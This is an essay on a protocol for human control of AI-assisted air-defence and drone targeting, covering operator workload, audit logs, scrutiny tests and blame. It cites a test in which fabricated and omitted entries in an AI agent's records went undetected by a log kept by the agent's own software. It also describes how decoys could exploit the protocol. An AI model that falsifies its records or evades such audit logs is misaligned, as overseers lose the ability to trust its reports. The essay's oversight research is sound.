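In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives people effective control only if they can achieve their goals with it and have trained on it. Puscas, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, also warns that dashboards explaining an AI's reasoning add complexity, which can weaken human control. In this protocol, the operator sees the evidence, the deadline and who currently has control. The software's full reasoning goes into the record for reviewers, who have time to read it.

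The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a stricter standard in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They suggest that the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. They also say the commander must hold fire unless able to judge the target without relying on machine assessment or preprocessed data. The protocol meets the first condition with its separate answers, but not the second. Hiding the classification removes only the last layer of machine judgement, because the radar track is itself produced by software, and nobody could judge the raw signal in twelve seconds.

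### A ceiling on requests

In experiments on supervising several vehicles, performance has dropped significantly once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time, or 84 seconds in every two minutes. If an operator needs 30 of those seconds to watch the other tracks and answer the radio, the remaining 54 allow two referrals of 27 seconds each. The protocol therefore allows each operator at most two referrals in any two minutes, and only one at a time.

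An operator can be overloaded even when the average number of referrals is low. Suppose six referrals arrive in an hour, in three simultaneous pairs. Answering all six would take 162 seconds, less than 5% of the hour, but a lone operator can answer only one from each pair.

The next table shows the share of referrals that would come in while every operator was busy, if referrals arrived at random and none could wait. It leaves out the limit of two referrals in two minutes.

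| Operators | One referral a minute | One every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |

A second operator helps a great deal in this calculation. But real raids do not arrive at random, so planners should base the number of operators on the largest burst they expect.

Some evidence suggests the limit is higher. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely guiding automated vehicles past road works could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But these operators were alert and refreshed, and a car at road works can usually wait.

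When the crew reaches the ceiling, another operator who is already following the situation takes the next case. If nobody is free, the commander slows the tempo. Attack drones can circle, and an attacking force can postpone strikes. An air-defence commander can't delay a missile, but can send friendly aircraft out of the sector so that fewer tracks are doubtful. If the commander can't slow the tempo either, the fallback applies. The software never shortens the time for judgement to fit in more cases, and it records every time the crew reaches the ceiling.

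### One doubtful track

On a quiet night, the operator takes the track at second 3. The neighbouring battery's data arrive at second 14 and confirm that an object is there. The object is descending towards the runway, but from an unusual direction. The operator presses "can't tell" and then "hold".

If the object is a damaged aircraft, the crew survive. If it is a cruise missile on a similar path, it gets past the interceptors, and people at the base have only the 30 seconds plus the missile's remaining flight time to reach shelter. The protocol uses the time well, but it cannot supply evidence the radar never collected.

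### A saturation attack

Suppose 20 clear missile tracks and six doubtful ones arrive within two minutes, with two operators on duty. The missile count triggers a request for automatic fire. One operator spends perhaps ten seconds reading the briefing and confirming, and the battery then engages the 20 missiles without individual approvals. The operators can still veto a launch, but they cannot seriously check 20 tracks in that time. People exercised most of the judgement about those launches earlier, when they set the standing authorisation.

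The operators can take at most four of the six doubtful tracks, and the software assigns them the ones where a human decision is expected to help most. The battery holds fire on the other two. If each of those has a 40% chance of being a missile, an average of 0.8 missiles get through because of this rule. Far more would have got through if the operators had not confirmed the switch to automatic fire.

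An enemy who knew the protocol could exploit it. Four decoys that looked like damaged aircraft would use up both operators' referrals for two minutes. Eight cheap drones that looked like missiles could trigger a request for automatic fire while friendly aircraft were nearby. The commander can exclude active flight corridors from automatic fire, but a missile flying along a corridor is then more likely to get through.

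### A lost link

The protocol costs the most military effect when a weapon loses its link to the operator.

The Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact. A small attack drone near the front has no such airfield, but it can fly to an empty field. Under the protocol, it may continue to a target only if it will hit within ten seconds of the operator's last confirmation, and only in an area that planners have found free of civilians. At 25 metres a second, the drone would be at most 250 metres from the target at that confirmation, and someone walking could cover about 14 metres before it hit.

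Jamming often breaks the link earlier, so many drones would abort. An army that followed this rule could lose much of the gain in hit rate that Bondar attributes to autonomous navigation. A commander could allow a longer gap for a radar on an empty hillside, where a passer-by is unlikely, but that gap would be much harder to justify on a village street.

When communications are offline, cooperating aircraft can carry on with a plan and share what they detect, but the commander still can't take another look at the target. In one DARPA programme, a single commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and *GURU* (2026) notes that some trials took place with communications offline.

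### Records that outsiders can check

For each human decision, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. This protocol adds the operator's first answer, the referral threshold, deadline and fallback that shaped the case, and the names of the people who chose those settings.

A digital signature shows which key signed a record. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and changing even one bit of the record changes the hash. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, an outside party who has kept a copy of the later hashes can detect a change to an old entry.

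Neither method can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an AI agent's records. A chained log kept by the software that ran the agent exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A weapon's launches should therefore go into a log that the targeting software does not control, with copies stored away from the command post.

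Gubrud and Altmann designed a scheme of this kind for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones. Inspectors can't tell the two apart by looking at the hardware, and states would not let them read the software. Even if they did, someone could load a different version after the inspectors left. The scheme therefore checks attacks after they have happened:

1. The control console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and commander carry physical keys with identity codes, and the weapon will not work without them.
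2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores a hash of this record with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately detects the shot and records its time.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. If the organisation later investigates an attack, the state hands over the record and inspectors check that it produces the same hash.

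The command's timestamp must be earlier than the shot's. The console's hash on the weapon also shows that the console and weapon were in contact. The hashes reveal nothing useful to an enemy, so the state can keep its tactics secret until they no longer matter.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that the delay before a record is released could be months, though probably not much more than a year. Inspectors would choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Warning signs would include reactions that seem too fast for a person and a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

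The method has precedents in arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 using cryptographic commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. A commitment fixes the contents of a declaration before they are revealed. Nuclear inspectors can also measure the weapon itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe inspectors using neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They argue that AI has no comparable test. The glass boxes avoid this problem because they verify an attack rather than a capability, but a state could still keep autonomous software ready for a major war.

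The scheme is weakest for drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Altmann suggests sending their data to the control station before impact and calculating the hashes there. That needs a working link, so if a drone were jammed, its record would end before the part investigators most need. Altmann also lists cheating and automatic close-in defences as problems for further study.

### A button press and a judgement

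A valid record shows that someone used the operator's key and pressed a button while certain data were on the screen. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. It is even harder to prove that the person thought about it, because someone who approved 200 machine suggestions without reading them would still leave a valid record for each one.

Response times can sometimes show that an operator did not read the whole briefing, such as when it takes eight seconds to read and the operator approves after two. But if supervisors punished fast answers, operators could simply wait before answering.

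Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested several possible signs of careful checking. They had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent whose code sometimes passed the basic automatic tests despite containing a fault. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the fault, so the difference overstates how well time measures scrutiny.

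The other signs were less useful. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught faults from missed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. An armed force would therefore learn little about whether operators had missed a fault by asking if they were sure or by monitoring their hearts.

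Another sign is how often an operator overrules the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing that rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the software is wrong in one referral out of ten, an operator who caught every error would have only a 0.5% chance of agreeing with it 50 times in a row. If it is wrong in one out of a hundred, the chance is about 61%, so 50 agreements in a row prove almost nothing. This method works best on doubtful cases and is least useful for very accurate weapons.

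Planted test cases measure scrutiny more directly, but it takes many of them to assess one person. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard index of how well people distinguish errors from correct cases:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the index has a standard error of about 0.25. If an operator catches 50% of errors in that test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the true hit rate at that false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

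At 27 seconds each, those 200 cases would take 90 minutes in a simulator, but an operator who knows they are being tested may try harder than usual. Presenting one unannounced case per shift would be more realistic but would take 200 shifts. Armed forces could combine results from many operators, which would measure the protocol well but give little information about any one operator.

Test cases may also need to be frequent to keep people alert. In a small sample from the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped because they made targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Airport screeners whose monthly results on planted images fall below a standard must take remedial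 training.

Planted cases can show that an operator usually checks, and response times can show that the operator had time to check in a particular case. Even together, they can't show that the operator did check before a disputed attack. The answer saved before the software's classification appears is the strongest evidence of the three, because the operator could not have copied it from the screen, but it might still be a guess.

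These tests should begin before the weapon enters service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. A checklist would not reveal this problem. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the alternative of having people monitor a system for a set time and counting how often they detect and correct its mistakes. If crews fail such a test when they have 12 seconds to make a judgement, the armed force has to change the protocol, because more instructions will not give them more time.

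### When automatic checks hide errors

Software reliably enforces whatever limit it is given, even a wrong one. If planners draw the defended sector over a civilian flight route, every shot inside the sector passes the check, and the log shows no violation. Reviewers therefore need to examine a sample of the cases the software cleared, as well as the ones it referred.

Good software can also leave people less able to work without it. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that balances the cost of practice against the cost of errors. In their simulation, a better automatic checker raised the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it was working. But the organisation stopped routine practice, and when the checker first failed, the share detected was 21.5% instead of 75.0%.

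Those figures are simulated, but there is some real evidence of the same pattern. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

Regular practice is the obvious way to maintain operators' skills. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and they take an operating test each year. A protocol could likewise require battery crews to classify a set number of simulated tracks without the software. The practice would take staff time, and commanders will be tempted to cut it as the software improves.

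### Blame for other people's choices

A detailed record could make it easier to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for people who take the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the system at the operator's expense instead of protecting the driver.

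Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. The operators' actions made the accident worse, but news reports blamed "human error" and gave much less attention to the control room's design.

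The protocol creates the same danger. After a wrongful attack, investigators would have the operator's name, two recorded answers and the time of every button press. The commander who put one person on duty and the designer who allowed twelve seconds for a judgement might not appear in the file. The record therefore includes the settings and who chose them. If the crew was over its ceiling, the inquiry should start with whoever set the staffing.

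Gubrud and Altmann take the stricter view that technical limitations do not excuse commanders or operators from responsibility, and that an operator who lacks proper control must refuse to use the weapon. This gives commanders a strong reason to reject bad equipment. But refusal is much less realistic for a junior operator during a raid, who would have to disobey an order and leave the base undefended. A fairer rule would let operators report an unworkable display before deployment and require the commander to answer in writing.

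Manufacturers also need a reason to improve their designs. According to Technology and Society, the United States indemnifies them against battlefield accidents. A company can therefore sell a confusing display while the operator bears the consequences. The essay argues for ending this protection, especially for autonomous weapons.

### When holding fire costs lives

The protocol's most serious harm is to people whom a faster or more automatic defence would have saved. A missile that gets through because an operator pressed "can't tell" may kill dozens of people in a barracks. Technology and Society argues that there will be an obligation to use autonomous targeting if it ever proves better than people at this work, but calls that a very high bar.

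Gubrud and Altmann want to ban most autonomous weapons but would exempt some defences against incoming projectiles. These weapons would wait as long as possible for a human decision and fire automatically only when safety made it imperative. This rule is the opposite of holding fire at second 27. But they would never allow a weapon to attack people autonomously, and the doubtful track could be a missile or a crewed aircraft.

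The commander can settle part of this in advance. At a desert base with its airspace closed to all aircraft, a doubtful track is much more likely to be a missile, and an exception that lets the battery fire at second 27 may be reasonable. Beside a civilian airport, the same exception could lead the battery to shoot down an airliner. The commander should have to sign any such exception, state a reason and an end date, and withdraw it as soon as aircraft start using the airspace again.
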